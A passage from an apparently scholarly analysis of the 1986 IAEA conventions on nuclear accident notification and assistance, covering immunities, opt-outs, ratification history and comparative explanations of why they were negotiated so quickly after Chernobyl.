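Leaving responsibility out of Article 7 made practical sense. Most helpers will have had nothing to do with the accident, and they need to know at once whether they will be reimbursed. If payment had depended on fault, the experts would have had to address liability for the accident itself, which they could hardly have settled in four weeks. But a narrower rule could have barred a State where an accident began from charging other States for help in dealing with it. That would have met much of Luxembourg's objection, and governments would have had to agree only on where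 the accident began, which is usually much easier than agreeing on whose fault it was.

### Immunities and claims

Article 8 protects foreign personnel whom the requesting State has accepted. They are immune from arrest, detention and legal process for what they do in performing their duties, and exempt from taxes on that work. The requesting State may not tax or seize their equipment. The personnel must still respect local law, and the requesting State need not give these privileges to its own nationals or permanent residents.

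Article 10(2) deals with harm that occurs on the requesting State's territory while the team is helping. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the requesting State must:

- refrain from suing the helper;
- deal with any claims that third parties bring against the helper;
- hold the helper harmless, so that the helper doesn't end up paying those claims;
- compensate the helper for deaths and injuries among its personnel, and for lost or damaged equipment other than consumables.

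The helper keeps this protection even if the people who caused the harm were grossly negligent, but loses it if they committed wilful misconduct. The 1984 guidelines had no exception for wilful misconduct.

The US expert said it would be easier for his government to offer help if States accepted Articles 8 and 10 in full. Sweden's expert said experience had shown that speed could be critical to saving lives, so it would be valuable for States to have agreed beforehand on rules for moving people and equipment quickly.

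Argentina's expert thought the drafters had mainly been concerned with protecting the helper. He accepted that a State might want guarantees for its personnel, but he called the immunities "quite unrealistic" in an emergency. He thought the draft was essentially an ordinary commercial service contract, and that it was unreasonable to put one in a treaty. He also said Article 10 disregarded important ethical principles, because the helper took no responsibility for damage it caused, while a State already suffering from an accident had to bear both its own losses and the helper's.

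This description of Article 10 is accurate, except that it overlooks the exception for wilful misconduct. Whether the arrangement is unfair seems to depend partly on whether the helper is reimbursed. A team that comes free has a good claim to protection from lawsuits, but one that recovers all its costs and bears none of the risk is better protected than most commercial contractors, who usually have to insure against their own negligence. The helper also keeps immediate charge of its crew, so it can prevent careless mistakes more easily than the requesting State can. On the other hand, a government that recovers only its costs has no profit from which to pay a large claim, and it can avoid the risk altogether by refusing to help.

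Malaysia's expert had difficulty with Article 8 because his country's laws and regulations would normally apply to the matters it covered. Unlike the Argentine expert, he did not criticise the principle behind the article. He noted that a country could declare that it was not bound by the obligations in Articles 8, 10 and 13.

### An invented case

Suppose State A has a reactor accident and asks State B for a decontamination team, which costs $2 million. While clearing a road, one of the team's drivers carelessly wrecks a privately owned warehouse, causing $0.5 million of damage. The table covers the case where the owner has a valid claim and can enforce it.

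| Terms | State A bears | State B bears |
|---|---|---|
| Default rules, with reimbursement | 2.5 million | Nothing |
| A has opted out of Article 10(2) in full | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| A has opted out for gross negligence only | 2.5 million | Nothing, because the driver was merely careless |
| B waives its costs, and Article 10(2) applies | 0.5 million | 2 million |
| B waives its costs, and A has opted out of Article 10(2) in full | Nothing | 2.5 million |

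Under the default rules, A could owe even more. If the accident contaminated one of B's robots, worth 0.3 million, beyond recovery, A would owe 2.8 million in total. The figures would be the same if the accident had begun at a reactor in B and A was only a contaminated neighbour, the case that worried Luxembourg.

An opt-out from Article 10 shifts the loss less reliably than the table suggests. The driver may be immune from suit under Article 8, unless A has opted out of that as well, and A's courts may refuse to hear a claim against a foreign government. The owner of the warehouse might therefore get nothing from either State. If the owner won damages from B, B could argue that the damages were an expense "in connection with the assistance" and add them to its bill under Article 7. The convention doesn't clearly rule this out, so A might end up paying the 2.5 million despite its opt-out.

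Article 10 also has a geographical limit. If the assisting team's work blew radioactive dust into a third State, the requesting State would arguably have no duty to protect the assisting State from claims there, because the harm would have occurred outside the requesting State's territory.

### Disagreeing inside the treaty

Argentina and the United States disagreed about these protections, so the drafters let each State decide, on joining, whether to accept them. Under Article 8(9), a State can declare that it isn't bound, in whole or in part, by the immunities and tax exemptions in Article 8(2) and (3). Under Article 10(5), it can reject Article 10(2) in whole or in part, or refuse to apply it in cases of gross negligence. Article 13(3) lets it opt out of binding procedures for settling disputes. A State can withdraw any of these declarations later. France's expert reserved his country's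 right to use all three opt-outs before the expert meeting had ended.

Letting States opt out worked for Articles 8 and 10 because these articles mainly bind a State when it is receiving help. If Argentina opts out, foreign teams have less protection in Argentina, but Brazil can still promise them full protection in Brazil. An opt-out from the duty to notify would have been far more damaging because it would have removed the main thing other countries wanted from the treaty.

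A State that opts out must still give helpers the "necessary" privileges and immunities under Article 8(1), although neither the drafters nor the convention defined what is necessary.

The drawback is that countries again have to negotiate some terms during an emergency. A helper may set its own terms when it answers a request, so it could demand from Argentina the protection that Argentina had refused to promise in the treaty. The State Department had wanted a convention in 1981 largely to avoid negotiating such matters while a reactor was out of control.

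The opt-outs also did not help Luxembourg, because the convention has none for Article 7. According to the IAEA's record, Ireland's delegate told the special session that one of the convention's defects was its "evasion of the issue of liability". Ireland still signed, but opted out of the main provisions of Articles 8 and 10.

### Which provisions States rejected

By July 2026, 127 States were parties to the Assistance Convention. A count of the declarations they lodged with the IAEA shows that 36 opted out of the dispute procedures in Article 13(2), more than opted out of any other provision. The immunities and the rules on claims each had 33 opt-outs.

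Of the 33 States that limited Article 10(2), 24 rejected it completely and eight rejected it only for gross negligence or something close to it. The United States, the remaining State, declared that it would be bound towards each other State only as far as that State was bound itself. The Convention provides for such reciprocity only in disputes, though the general law on reservations may well have the same effect for Articles 8 and 10.

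Twenty States rejected Article 8(2) and (3) completely. Others objected to particular privileges or made them subject to national law. For example, Norway refused to give foreign personnel immunity from civil lawsuits, and Eritrea refused it for damage from accidents involving their cars. Britain agreed to exempt another State's personnel from income tax only if that State was helping without charge, which suggests that Britain, too, thought the protection should depend on the price of the help.

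The opt-outs that States chose when they joined did not always match their objections in 1986. Argentina joined in 1990 and opted out of all three provisions. Malaysia joined in 1987 and opted out only of the dispute procedures, so it accepted the immunities that its expert had found difficult. Luxembourg acceded in September 2000 without any declaration, although Article 7 had not changed.

Fifteen States, including France, India and Spain, have fully opted out of all three provisions. These three countries have power reactors, so they could need the help that the rules are meant to encourage. Canada and South Korea, which also have large nuclear industries, fully rejected the protections in Articles 8 and 10 but accepted the dispute procedures.

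Even so, 87 of the 127 States made no declaration limiting either Article 8 or Article 10. They include the three countries that Chernobyl affected most (Russia, Ukraine and Belarus), as well as Germany and Brazil. Among newer parties, Cambodia and Myanmar opted out of several provisions in 2022, while the IAEA's change log for the convention shows that Liberia, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2024 and 2025 without any declarations.

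## Adoption, signature and entry into force

The experts agreed on two texts in August, but neither was yet binding. Governments adopted both in September without reopening negotiations, and both conventions were in force ten months after the accident. Wide participation took far longer. Five years after the Notification Convention entered into force, 58 States were parties to it, fewer than half as many as today.

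### Final clauses written for speed

A treaty's final clauses set out how States join it and when it takes effect. Under the texts that the IAEA sent to the special session, each convention would enter into force thirty days after only three States had consented to be bound, and a State had to ratify only if it signed "subject to ratification". The texts also removed other causes of delay: they allowed provisional application, let States opt out of binding dispute settlement and had no article on reservations.

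Argentina's expert objected to two of these choices. He said that because a State that signed without mentioning ratification was bound at once, mere silence would create rights and obligations. He called this something of a novelty and thought it would make signing more difficult. He also found the threshold of three States "a worrying indication of the interests which lay behind the convention", though he didn't say whose interests he meant.

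The three-State threshold for entry into force came up again in September. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Philippine delegate noted that the Agency had 113 members and said the threshold should represent the international community more realistically. He doubted that consent from three States would do much to achieve the conventions' aims. He also complained that, with only about a month of drafting, governments had not been able to study the texts thoroughly. His government and 50 other member States had sent no expert to the July meeting, so nearly half the membership had to judge a text that others had written. Despite his objections, he joined the consensus.

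A high threshold for entry into force makes most sense when a State loses something by going first. A government that gives up a weapon, for example, may want to know that its rivals are doing the same. A State gives up little by promising to warn its neighbours, even if no other State has made that promise, so there was no strong reason to make the first few States wait for the rest. The drawback of a low threshold is that a treaty may be in force but cover few reactors.

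### One week in September

When the Board commended the two conventions on Monday 22 September, it sent the General Conference the texts together with the rejected proposals on scope and the record of the experts' complaints.

The Resident Representatives had finished their informal draft of the final document three days before that. In this draft, which the IAEA circulated to the session, the Conference would also ask signatories to apply the conventions provisionally "whenever possible". The Conference would take note of States' declarations on other nuclear accidents as well, although the nuclear-weapon States did not formally make theirs until 24 September.

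The session opened 13 days past the 90-day limit. According to IAEA records, the temporary president explained that the Board had expected the Conference to suspend the rule, and the Conference did so without discussion.

During the debate, delegates said what they regretted in the texts but did not change the wording. Late on the second day, Colombia's delegate said that a consensus seemed to be emerging and that none of the comments altered the substance. Any State that reopened one article would have invited others to reopen theirs, and the compromise on weapons had taken until the last afternoon in August to settle. A dissatisfied government could also more easily sign and put its complaint on record. The Conference adopted both conventions on Friday 26 September.

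### Signatures and the first parties

By a count of the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database, the Dutch government's public register of treaties, 50 States signed the Notification Convention that day. They included about 40 of the 62 whose experts had drafted it. Seven more signed by 2 October, while delegations were still in Vienna for the Agency's annual conference, and then nobody signed for the rest of 1986, even though signature had also opened in New York. (The register omits East Germany, which no longer exists but which Watanabe lists as a signatory, so each total is probably one too low.)

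For many governments, signing was only a first step. Panama's delegate told the session he had authority to sign both conventions without reservation, and he signed, but Panama didn't ratify until 1999. Sudan's delegate trusted that its Constituent Assembly would ratify, but Sudan still has not. The Philippines' delegate said he would sign, but the register shows no signature, only an accession in 1997.

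Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented to the Notification Convention by signature alone on the first day, and their consents brought it into force on 27 October 1986. Of the three, only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power plants. It was therefore the only country with such plants that was fully bound to report accidents at them for the first eleven weeks, until Finland became the fourth party in January 1987.

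In those weeks, provisional application widened coverage more than entry into force did. Britain, West Germany, Greece and the Soviet republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia applied the Notification Convention from the day they signed, and the Netherlands applied it from 27 October. Britain and West Germany had large nuclear industries, and Chernobyl was in Ukraine. Austria's foreign minister said that his country would comply with the conventions before they took effect.

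Greece promised to apply the conventions provisionally only within its existing laws, and the Netherlands would start only once each convention applied to at least one other State. The Philippines worried that provisional rights and obligations might cause problems. North Korea's case partly supports this worry. The country promised provisional application when it signed in September 1986 but has never ratified, so its position is still unclear forty years later.

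The Assistance Convention took longer to enter into force. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident or radiological emergency*, only Norway consented to it on the first day. The Soviet Union ratified on 23 December, and Ukraine and Byelorussia on 26 January 1987, so the convention entered into force on 26 February with four parties. Ukraine and Byelorussia had their own seats at the United Nations and the IAEA, but Moscow ran their foreign policy, so in effect two governments, Norway and the Soviet Union, had brought a worldwide treaty into force. This was roughly what the Philippines had worried about.

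Several States ratified the Notification Convention quickly but took much longer to ratify the Assistance Convention. The gap was five years for Sweden, 12 for Canada and 22 for Denmark. The most likely reason is that the Assistance Convention affects taxes, lawsuits and immunities, so a government may have to change its domestic law before ratifying.

### How much time the low threshold saved

The treaty on protecting nuclear material needed 21 ratifications. If the Notification Convention had needed as many, and States had joined on the same dates, it would have entered into force in February 1988, about 16 months later than it did. That would have been 17 months after it opened for signature, compared with almost seven years for the earlier treaty. The Notification Convention's lower threshold therefore explains only part of the difference. Governments also moved faster after Chernobyl.

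A later treaty, on spent fuel and radioactive waste, had a stricter rule for entry into force. It required 25 ratifications, including 15 from States with an operational nuclear power plant (IAEA, *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management*, 2018). By a rough count, the same rule would have delayed the Notification Convention's entry into force until 1989, but the treaty would then have bound a good share of the countries where an accident could happen.

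### When the nuclear-weapon States were bound

All five recognised nuclear-weapon States signed the Notification Convention on 26 September 1986 and became parties between four months and three and a half years later.

| State | Ratified | In force for that State | Time since signing | Binding dispute settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 23 December 1986 | 24 January 1987 | 4 months | Opted out |
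| China | 10 September 1987 | 11 October 1987 | 12 months | Opted out |
| United States | 19 September 1988 | 20 October 1988 | 25 months | Opted out |
| France | 6 March 1989 | 6 April 1989 | 30 months | Opted out |
| Britain | 9 February 1990 | 12 March 1990 | 41 months | Accepted |

The Soviet Union, whose silence had prompted the convention, was the first of the five to become a party, nine months after the accident. Britain was the last, but it had applied the convention provisionally since the day it signed. The United States had also promised in September 1986 that it would report accidents on the Article 1 list until it ratified. The register does not list France or China as having applied the convention provisionally, so France, with one of the world's largest reactor fleets, was not covered for two and a half years.

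India had criticised the text more harshly than anyone, and when it ratified it declared that the convention had "serious and inherent defects". Yet it became a party in February 1988, before the United States, France or Britain. It said it was relying on the nuclear-weapon States' assurances about other accidents. Britain repeated its own assurance when it ratified, this time referring to military "facilities or equipment", which seems to cover a warhead being moved by road as well as one at a base.

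### Reservations and disputes

Egypt's expert had warned in August that, without an article on reservations, the parties would have to agree on each convention's object and purpose. Some States went beyond the opt-outs in the texts. The Assistance Convention has no opt-out from Article 9, under which States help foreign teams and equipment cross their territory. But Saudi Arabia declared that it would not facilitate transit for States with which it had no diplomatic relations, and Syria also made a reservation to the article. This could matter in an emergency if the quickest route lay through either country.

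The Notification Convention has had less trouble. None of the declarations in the register narrows the duty to notify, and several States used theirs to complain that the duty is too narrow. Italy, whose expert had refused to join a consensus on Article 1, signed on the first day and ratified in 1990 with a statement that States should report every accident, even one with purely domestic effects. France had claimed in 1986 that States could withhold information for reasons of national security, but its declaration on ratifying mentions only disputes. The only objections in the register are Israel's, to statements by Iraq and Saudi Arabia that joining did not mean recognising Israel. Israel applied the test that had worried Egypt, calling Iraq's statement incompatible with the conventions' "purposes and objectives", but the disagreement was unrelated to nuclear accidents.

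The opt-out from binding dispute settlement has probably done more harm. Under the full procedure, if two States go to arbitration but cannot organise it within six months, either may ask the President of the International Court of Justice or the UN Secretary-General to appoint arbitrators, so neither can stall indefinitely. But this does not apply if either State has opted out of both arbitration and the Court.

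At least 37 of the 132 States parties have opted out in whole or in part. Because one opt-out is enough to block a case, the full procedure is available between only about half of all possible pairs of parties (4,465 of 8,646). Other States cannot use it against the United States, Russia, China or France unless they agree. This further weakens the trigger in Article 1, because other States cannot require a court or arbitrator to review a decision not to notify by many of the States with the largest nuclear programmes.

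The drafters probably could not have done better. When it ratified, the Soviet Union insisted that no dispute could go to arbitration or the Court without the consent of all parties. Indonesia's expert had said much the same in August. A compulsory procedure might have kept out or delayed four of the five nuclear-weapon States, and a duty to warn is worth having even when no court can enforce it.

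### Participation since 1986

One year after the accident, the Notification Convention was in force for ten States. The number of parties did not match the number of States that had signed in the first week until about 1991. Some of those early signatories took much longer to ratify. Belgium, which has nuclear power plants, ratified in 1999, and Niger and Zimbabwe in 2021. Côte d'Ivoire, whose delegate had been elected president of the special session, ratified in 2020.

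The convention gives a country without reactors little reason to join quickly. Under Article 2, a party must notify any State that a release may affect, whether or not that State has joined. A non-party would therefore get the first warning anyway, though it would have no right under the treaty to demand it.

The Notification Convention now has 132 States as parties, five more than the Assistance Convention. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's list, 31 of the 132 have operating nuclear power plants, which seems to be every State that does. Most of the States that joined recently are in Central Asia. Turkmenistan joined both conventions in 2023, and Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined both in 2025. Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Holy See, North Korea, Sierra Leone and Sudan signed the Notification Convention in 1986 or 1987 but have not ratified it.

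## Competing explanations of the speed

In May 1985 the US State Department saw no prospect of a treaty on nuclear accidents. Fifteen months later, experts from 62 States had agreed on two. The delegates gave several reasons for the change, and each has different lessons for anyone who wants to repeat it. If the accident was the main reason, governments can do little but wait for another. If the drafts were the main reason, governments should write drafts of the agreements they want. If the treaties passed because they required so little, a more demanding text might have taken years, however good the drafts were.

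### What the delegates thought

Some experts credited political will. According to the IAEA's record of their closing session, Czechoslovakia's expert said that it had allowed States to solve problems "which had earlier appeared insurmountable", and West Germany's expert also thought it had made the consensus possible. This explanation is hard to test, because the main evidence that governments had the will to agree is that they agreed. Ireland's expert said, more specifically, that Chernobyl had awakened governments, scientists and the public to the danger of serious effects far from a plant, and that "the force of that awakening" had led the experts to finish quickly. His explanation can be checked against other accidents that frightened people.

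Australia's expert stressed that the meeting had started from the Secretariat's drafts. The US expert also mentioned earlier texts, but he thought that States had only recently become ready for conventions, so on his account the texts alone had not been enough.

Other governments wanted to restore nuclear power's reputation. Italy's expert said that nuclear power needed effective international measures to become more acceptable to the public, and that without public support his government would find it difficult and inadvisable to continue developing it. Indonesia, which was studying a plant of its own, expected the conventions to restore "the full confidence of the international community" in nuclear energy. According to the IAEA's record of the special session, West Germany's delegate said that people's confidence needed to be restored, and the US delegate thought the session would have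 served no purpose unless it helped to do this. These governments had much to lose. Blix told the session that reactors generated 15 per cent of the world's electricity and that some political parties were promising to dismantle or phase them out. He was glad to see governments working together to "dispel the cloud which now hung over nuclear power".

Austria's expert thought the compromise was at "a comparatively low level", and India's expert found "congenital defects" in the drafts. Neither was trying to explain the speed, but their complaints suggest that the experts finished in four weeks because they removed whatever would have needed more time.

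Côte d'Ivoire's expert, speaking for the African Group and the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries), credited van Gorkom and the chairmen of the working groups. They clearly mattered on the last day, but their skill can hardly explain why so many governments had come to Vienna wanting a treaty.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers a general account of why policies sometimes change suddenly, drawing on interviews about US health and transport policy. It describes three largely separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. Occasionally an event or a change of government brings them together and opens a "policy window". People who already have a proposal can then attach it to the problem. The window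 closes when attention moves on, when nobody has a workable proposal, or when people feel they have dealt with the matter.

The 1986 case fits Kingdon's model well. Specialists had already written the guidelines, and the American proposal had been pending since 1981. Chernobyl then supplied the problem, and frightened voters changed the politics. Australia, Austria and the IAEA Secretariat acted as what Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs, people who push a favoured proposal when they get the chance.

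If, as Kingdon's account suggests, people stop pressing once they feel they have dealt with a problem, then signing two fairly easy conventions may have reduced the pressure for harder ones. Five years passed before governments asked for a treaty on reactor safety, which is consistent with this, but they might have taken just as long without the conventions.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares American responses to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls such disasters "focusing events", meaning sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. He found that they led to more policy change where an organised community of specialists was already pressing for it, as scientists and engineers were with earthquakes. The people who had worked on the IAEA's guidelines may have been such a community in 1986.

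The accident at Three Mile Island also meets Birkland's definition, so the concept alone can't explain why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island to guidelines. The obvious difference is that the fallout from Chernobyl landed on other countries. According to the IAEA's record, Colombia's delegate told the special session that the accident had brought in countries until then "far removed both geographically and technologically from nuclear problems". He also thought it debatable whether anyone would have made the effort without it.

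Both theories were built mainly to explain how a subject gets onto one government's agenda. They explain much less about what happens when 62 governments each have a veto. A window is also easy to identify in hindsight. If the July meeting had failed, an analyst could have said the window was too short, and nothing in the theory would have ruled this out.

### How lawyers have judged the texts

In a chapter of *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006), the nuclear lawyer Norbert Pelzer calls such quick success among 62 States extremely rare. He says the States could build on preparatory work, particularly the IAEA's. But he also says that, as a rule of thumb, having more participants in a negotiation raises the risk of a vague and less binding text, which supports Austria's complaint.

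In his view the Notification Convention creates "obligations for the willing only", because the State that has the accident decides whether the effects abroad are significant. He argues that if the convention had been in force in April 1986, the Soviet Union would probably still have kept silent, and would have been within its rights. The silence is plausible, but the legal claim goes too far, because the burning core met every condition in Article 1, whatever Moscow said about it.

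Pelzer also shows how the experts weakened the Assistance Convention during the four weeks. The Secretariat's draft would have required a State that received a request to "use its best endeavours" to provide the help promptly, within the limits of its capability. Blix told the experts on the opening day that this was a real obligation of good faith, although one that "does not go very far". They removed it anyway and kept only the duty to decide promptly and reply.

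The conventions were still a real achievement. Pelzer explains that before 1986, a lawyer arguing that Moscow had a duty to inform its neighbours would have had to rely on vague principles such as good neighbourliness. Sweden's expert said the Notification Convention would bind its parties to obligations of a type that no earlier multilateral treaty had contained. *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl* (Cameron 1988) also calls the two conventions a considerable achievement, and adds that they show how determined States were not to lose national control over nuclear matters.

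If Cameron is right, governments should have moved quickly on agreements that did not affect this control and slowly on those that did. Other treaties and crises provide a way to test this prediction.

### Eleven negotiations compared

The times in the table run from the shock, or from the call for action where there was no shock, to the adoption of a text. The cost entries are judgements based on what each text required of governments. They ignore how long the talks lasted, because counting that would make low cost explain speed by definition.

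| Agreement | Shock | Prepared text | Cost to States | Time taken | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model assistance agreements, 1967 | None | Yes | Very low | 3 years | No |
| Treaty on protecting nuclear material, 1979 | No single event | Yes, recommendations of 1972 | Moderate | 4 years | Yes |
| Guidelines on assistance and notification, 1984 and 1985 | Three Mile Island | Partly, the 1967 models | Very low | Nearly 5 and 6 years | No |
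| Notification and Assistance Conventions, 1986 | Chernobyl | Yes, the guidelines | Low | 5 months | Yes |
| European Community decision on notification, 1987 | Chernobyl | Yes, the 1986 convention | Low to moderate | 20 months | Yes |
| Joint Protocol on liability, 1988 | Chernobyl | Yes, two existing treaties | Low | 29 months | Yes |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Chernobyl | Yes, detailed safety standards | High | 8 years | Yes, but without sanctions |
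| Liability reform, 1997 | Chernobyl | Partly, the treaty of 1963 | High | 11 years | Yes |
| Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, 2015 | Fukushima | Partly, the 1994 convention | High as first proposed | Nearly 4 years | No |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | COVID-19 | Partly, existing health rules | High | Over 5 years | Yes, once in force |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | No single event | Partly, principles of 2019 | High for military powers | 13 years to a decision to draft | Undecided |

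### Text without a shock

The 1967 models show that a prepared text achieves little by itself. Rautenbach, Tonhauser and Wetherall, three IAEA lawyers writing in the same OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume as Pelzer, explain that the Agency worked on a multilateral agreement on emergency assistance in the mid-1960s but eventually judged it unattainable. The models were less demanding because they were optional, but governments still did not use them.

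The treaty on protecting nuclear material went better. Watanabe traces it to recommendations that the IAEA issued in 1972. In 1975 the States reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised that a convention was possible, and governments adopted one in 1979. So States can turn technical guidance into binding law without a disaster, but adoption took four years from the 1975 review, and the treaty did not enter into force until February 1987. It also dealt largely with material in international transport, where a State that takes care still depends on others to do the same.

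The best evidence about the role of the shock comes from the fifteen months before Chernobyl. By January 1985 the IAEA had published both sets of guidelines. The subject and forum were the same as in 1986, and a treaty would have demanded about as little of governments. Yet nobody was negotiating one, and the United States, which had first proposed it, had given up. Within four weeks of the explosion, the Board ordered the drafting. Neither the guidelines nor the modest demands can explain why governments changed their minds at that moment.

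### Shocks that led only to guidelines

Three Mile Island did have some effect. The American proposal of 1981 followed it, and in June 1979 the Board had already added mutual emergency assistance and the exchange of safety information to the IAEA's programme. Rautenbach and colleagues report that States recognised the benefits of a binding agreement even then, and saw the guidelines as a possible basis for a later treaty. Chernobyl led States to negotiate binding agreements seven years after Three Mile Island.

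Comparing the two accidents does not isolate the effect of the shock, because Chernobyl was worse and contaminated other countries, but it also happened when the guidelines already existed. An accident like Chernobyl in 1979 might also have led only to guidelines at first.

A third accident suggests that foreign fallout mattered. In 1987 people in the Brazilian city of Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four of them died from the radiation. Pelzer describes it as the most famous of the accidents with radioactive sources, which exposed a gap in the law much as Chernobyl had, though the risk was lower. The international response was a non-binding code of conduct, which the IAEA's Board approved in its present form in 2003. The contamination did not cross a border, so other governments could regard better control of such machines as a domestic matter.

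### The same shock, other subjects

The most useful comparisons are with the other things governments asked for in September 1986, because the same delegations were meeting in the same building, all frightened by the same accident.

Several states wanted binding safety rules for reactors. West Germany proposed making the IAEA's safety recommendations mandatory, and Austria had similar aims. According to the IAEA's record, the Philippine delegate also called for minimum standards that countries could commit to. Plenty of text for such rules already existed, since the IAEA had been writing safety standards for power plants since 1974 and, by Rautenbach and colleagues' count, had five codes and 55 guides by the time of the accident.

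Yet governments updated the codes in 1988 and left them voluntary. They didn't ask for a treaty until September 1991. The Director General had an outline ready four months later, so drafting had not caused the delay. The talks then took more than two years, partly because some States wanted the treaty to cover the whole fuel cycle, including waste. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in June 1994, covers only civil power plants on land. It is narrower than the Notification Convention, which also applies to military reactors.

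This is evidence against preparation being a sufficient cause, even when combined with a shock. Someone who thinks the drafts mattered most could reply, with some justification, that the 1984 guidelines already read like a treaty, whereas technical codes do not. But the Secretariat turned two sets of guidelines into draft conventions in two months in 1986, and the 1992 outline suggests that it could have done much the same for safety if the Board had asked.

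Cost explains the delay better. A duty to report an accident leaves a government free to run its reactors as it likes, while a binding safety standard may force it to rebuild or close them. Objections came up before negotiations began. Blix warned the special session that the variety of reactors would make mandatory rules difficult, and Britain's delegate ruled out an international inspectorate partly because of that variety and partly because of language problems. Ronald Reagan told the session in a message that each country was responsible for the safety of its own programme.

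Chernobyl may not have been the main cause of the 1994 convention. By 1991 the Soviet bloc was collapsing, and its successor governments had inherited reactors of the Chernobyl type. This probably gave Western governments a new reason to want common rules. If so, Chernobyl was not enough on its own, and the eight years in the table also include a second shock, the Soviet collapse, that helped bring about the convention.

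Liability followed a similar course, with the less demanding part again coming first. In September 1986 West Germany asked for a worldwide system based on the principle that the polluter pays, Britain supported a binding regime, and the Soviet Union proposed a new legal instrument. Two compensation treaties already existed, one mainly for Western Europe and one open to countries worldwide, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither, and victims in a country that belonged to one could not rely on the other.

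Watanabe reports that in March 1987 the IAEA's committee on liability decided to work first on a protocol linking the two treaties. It treated the liability of States for cross-border damage as a longer-term possibility. Governments adopted the Joint Protocol in September 1988, but took until September 1997 to revise the worldwide treaty and create an additional fund for victims. The revised treaty entered into force in 2003 with five parties, and the convention on the fund followed only in 2015.

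Two of the most powerful governments in the nuclear field said in 1986 that they wanted compensation rules, yet they still needed eleven years to get them. This is a problem for the view that political will explains the speed. One could say that they lacked enough will on this subject, but then the explanation depends on how much the rules would cost them.

The European Community's decision of December 1987 is a different kind of exception. It set a firmer rule than the 1986 convention on when a member must notify, yet the members adopted it within 20 months of the accident. Pelzer's rule about the number of participants may partly explain this, since there were only twelve members. But Community law could also make the decision binding without separate ratifications, so the case doesn't show what twelve States without such a system would have done.

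### Fukushima, COVID-19 and autonomous weapons

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors in Fukushima, Japan. The public was alarmed in many countries, and governments with nuclear industries again needed to restore confidence. Switzerland proposed amending the existing treaty on reactor safety so that new plants would have to be designed to avoid long-term contamination outside the site, and the same aim would guide improvements at existing plants. Upgrades to old reactors can be very expensive, and the United States and Russia opposed the amendment. At a conference in February 2015 the parties could not agree on it, and instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar aims but isn't binding.

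Governments also wanted to restore public confidence after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but they responded with a declaration. This is some evidence that the motive alone doesn't explain the speed of 1986, though it helps to explain what kind of agreement governments prefer after an accident. A government that mainly wants to reassure voters needs something visible and quick that doesn't disrupt its industry, and the 1986 conventions met all three requirements. But they didn't always reassure voters. Italians turned against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, little more than a year after Italy signed.

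COVID-19 was a far greater shock than Chernobyl, killing millions of people and disrupting life in every country. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted one in May 2025. Governments had argued over who would pay for preparation and over the sharing of vaccines, drugs and technology. Even in 2025 they left to an annex the details of one of the hardest bargains, in which countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and manufacturers would make part of their vaccines and drugs available in return. The Assembly set a target of May 2026 for the annex, which governments had to adopt before the agreement could open for signature. The agreement would then need 60 ratifications to enter into force, compared with three for each of the 1986 conventions.

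In May 1986 the Board had also set aside the most expensive subject, binding reactor standards, by giving it to a separate group. The experts could finish the two conventions without that group, whereas the negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement postponed a part that the rest depended on.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, have had no comparable shock. States began them in 2013 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), they agreed only in November 2026 to start developing rules. The experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The 1986 expert meeting also worked by consensus, so the need for consensus cannot by itself explain such a delay. The likelier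 reason is that states are reluctant to give up military advantages. The 1986 experts faced the same problem with nuclear weapons, and resolved it by making notification of accidents involving them optional.

### Which causes the comparisons separate

The cases suggest that a shock was necessary for the speed of 1986, though not for a treaty as such, and that a shock alone was not enough. After Chernobyl, governments took five months to agree on measures that demanded little of them, but eight or eleven years to agree on measures that demanded more. Modest demands alone were not enough either, because a treaty of about this strength had no prospects in 1985. The best-supported explanation is therefore that governments acted quickly because the shock crossed borders and the response demanded little of them.

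It is harder to say how much the prepared text contributed, because the table has no case with a large cross-border shock and a subject that demanded little of states, but no draft. The two 1986 conventions allow a small comparison. The Assistance Convention took more from the earlier guidelines, and the experts settled it with less trouble, but they finished the Notification Convention on the same day. The guidelines probably saved weeks or months, which might have determined whether the experts could finish in a four-week meeting before ministers met in September. Without the guidelines, the Board might also have hesitated to set such a deadline. These effects are plausible, but the comparisons do not prove them.

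Fear and the wish to protect nuclear power are also hard to separate, because Chernobyl caused both. Countries' positions give a partial clue. Austria and Denmark had renounced nuclear power and wanted treaties to make them safer from other countries' reactors. Italy, West Germany and the United States wanted to keep building or running their own. Since both groups supported the conventions, neither motive can have been the only one. The consent of the nuclear States mattered most, but the records do not show whether they would have agreed if their voters had been calm.

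Cost is hard to separate from complexity. Liability law involves insurers, courts and many national statutes, so reform would have been slow even if it had cost governments nothing. The politics of 1986 were also unusual. Gorbachev had been in power for little more than a year and wanted better relations with the West, and a Soviet government of 1979 might have refused to discuss the accident at all. The table can rule out some simple explanations, but eleven cases are too few to measure how much each of several possible causes contributed.

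### Whether the thin texts became stronger

Van Gorkom, Austria and Iran had all described the conventions as a first step. One defence of a weak treaty is that governments can improve it later, so any judgement of the bargain depends partly on whether they improved these conventions.

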